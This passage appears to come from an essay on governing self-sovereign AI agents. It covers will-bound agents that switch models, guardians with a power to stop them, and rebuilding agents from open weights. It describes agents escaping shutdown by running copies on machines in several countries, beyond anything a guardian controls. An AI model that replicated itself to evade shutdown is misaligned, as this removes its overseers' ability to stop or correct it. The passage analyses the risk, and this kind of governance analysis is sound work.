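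Hu and Long would avoid some shutdowns by letting the agent change models while the text of its will stays fixed. This keeps the agent from becoming obsolete, but the new model also interprets the will. One model might interpret a surveillance ban as covering face matching in old police recordings, while its replacement might not. Whoever selects the new model could therefore change the agent's values without editing the will. Hu and Long list this kind of drift as an unsolved problem.

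Of these designs, a guardian with a narrow power to stop the agent seems the most useful for an AI that could do serious harm, provided the guardian doesn't depend on the token vote. It works only while the agent depends on something the guardian controls, such as a server, a key or a shared wallet. An agent at Qu and colleagues' third stage, with copies on machines in several countries, might no longer depend on anything a guardian could switch off.

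### Starting another agent from the same model

All of these designs protect a particular running agent. If its model is open-weight, anyone else can build another agent from the same weights. They may not need to retrain the model, because an agent's behaviour also depends on the instructions, tools, memory and safeguards around it. Hu and Rong estimate in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* that a developer can rearrange these within hours to make an agent that behaves differently.

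Qu and colleagues observe that control by governments and cloud companies affects how common self-sovereign agents become, not whether any exist. Similarly, a seal could make one agent's surveillance ban very secure, and the ban might stay common if people choose the agent for that assurance, but the seal can't stop anyone from running another agent without the ban. A contractor who fails to break into the sealed agent can download its model, write new instructions and start a second agent the same day. If the contractor seals that one too, its victims will have no way to amend it.
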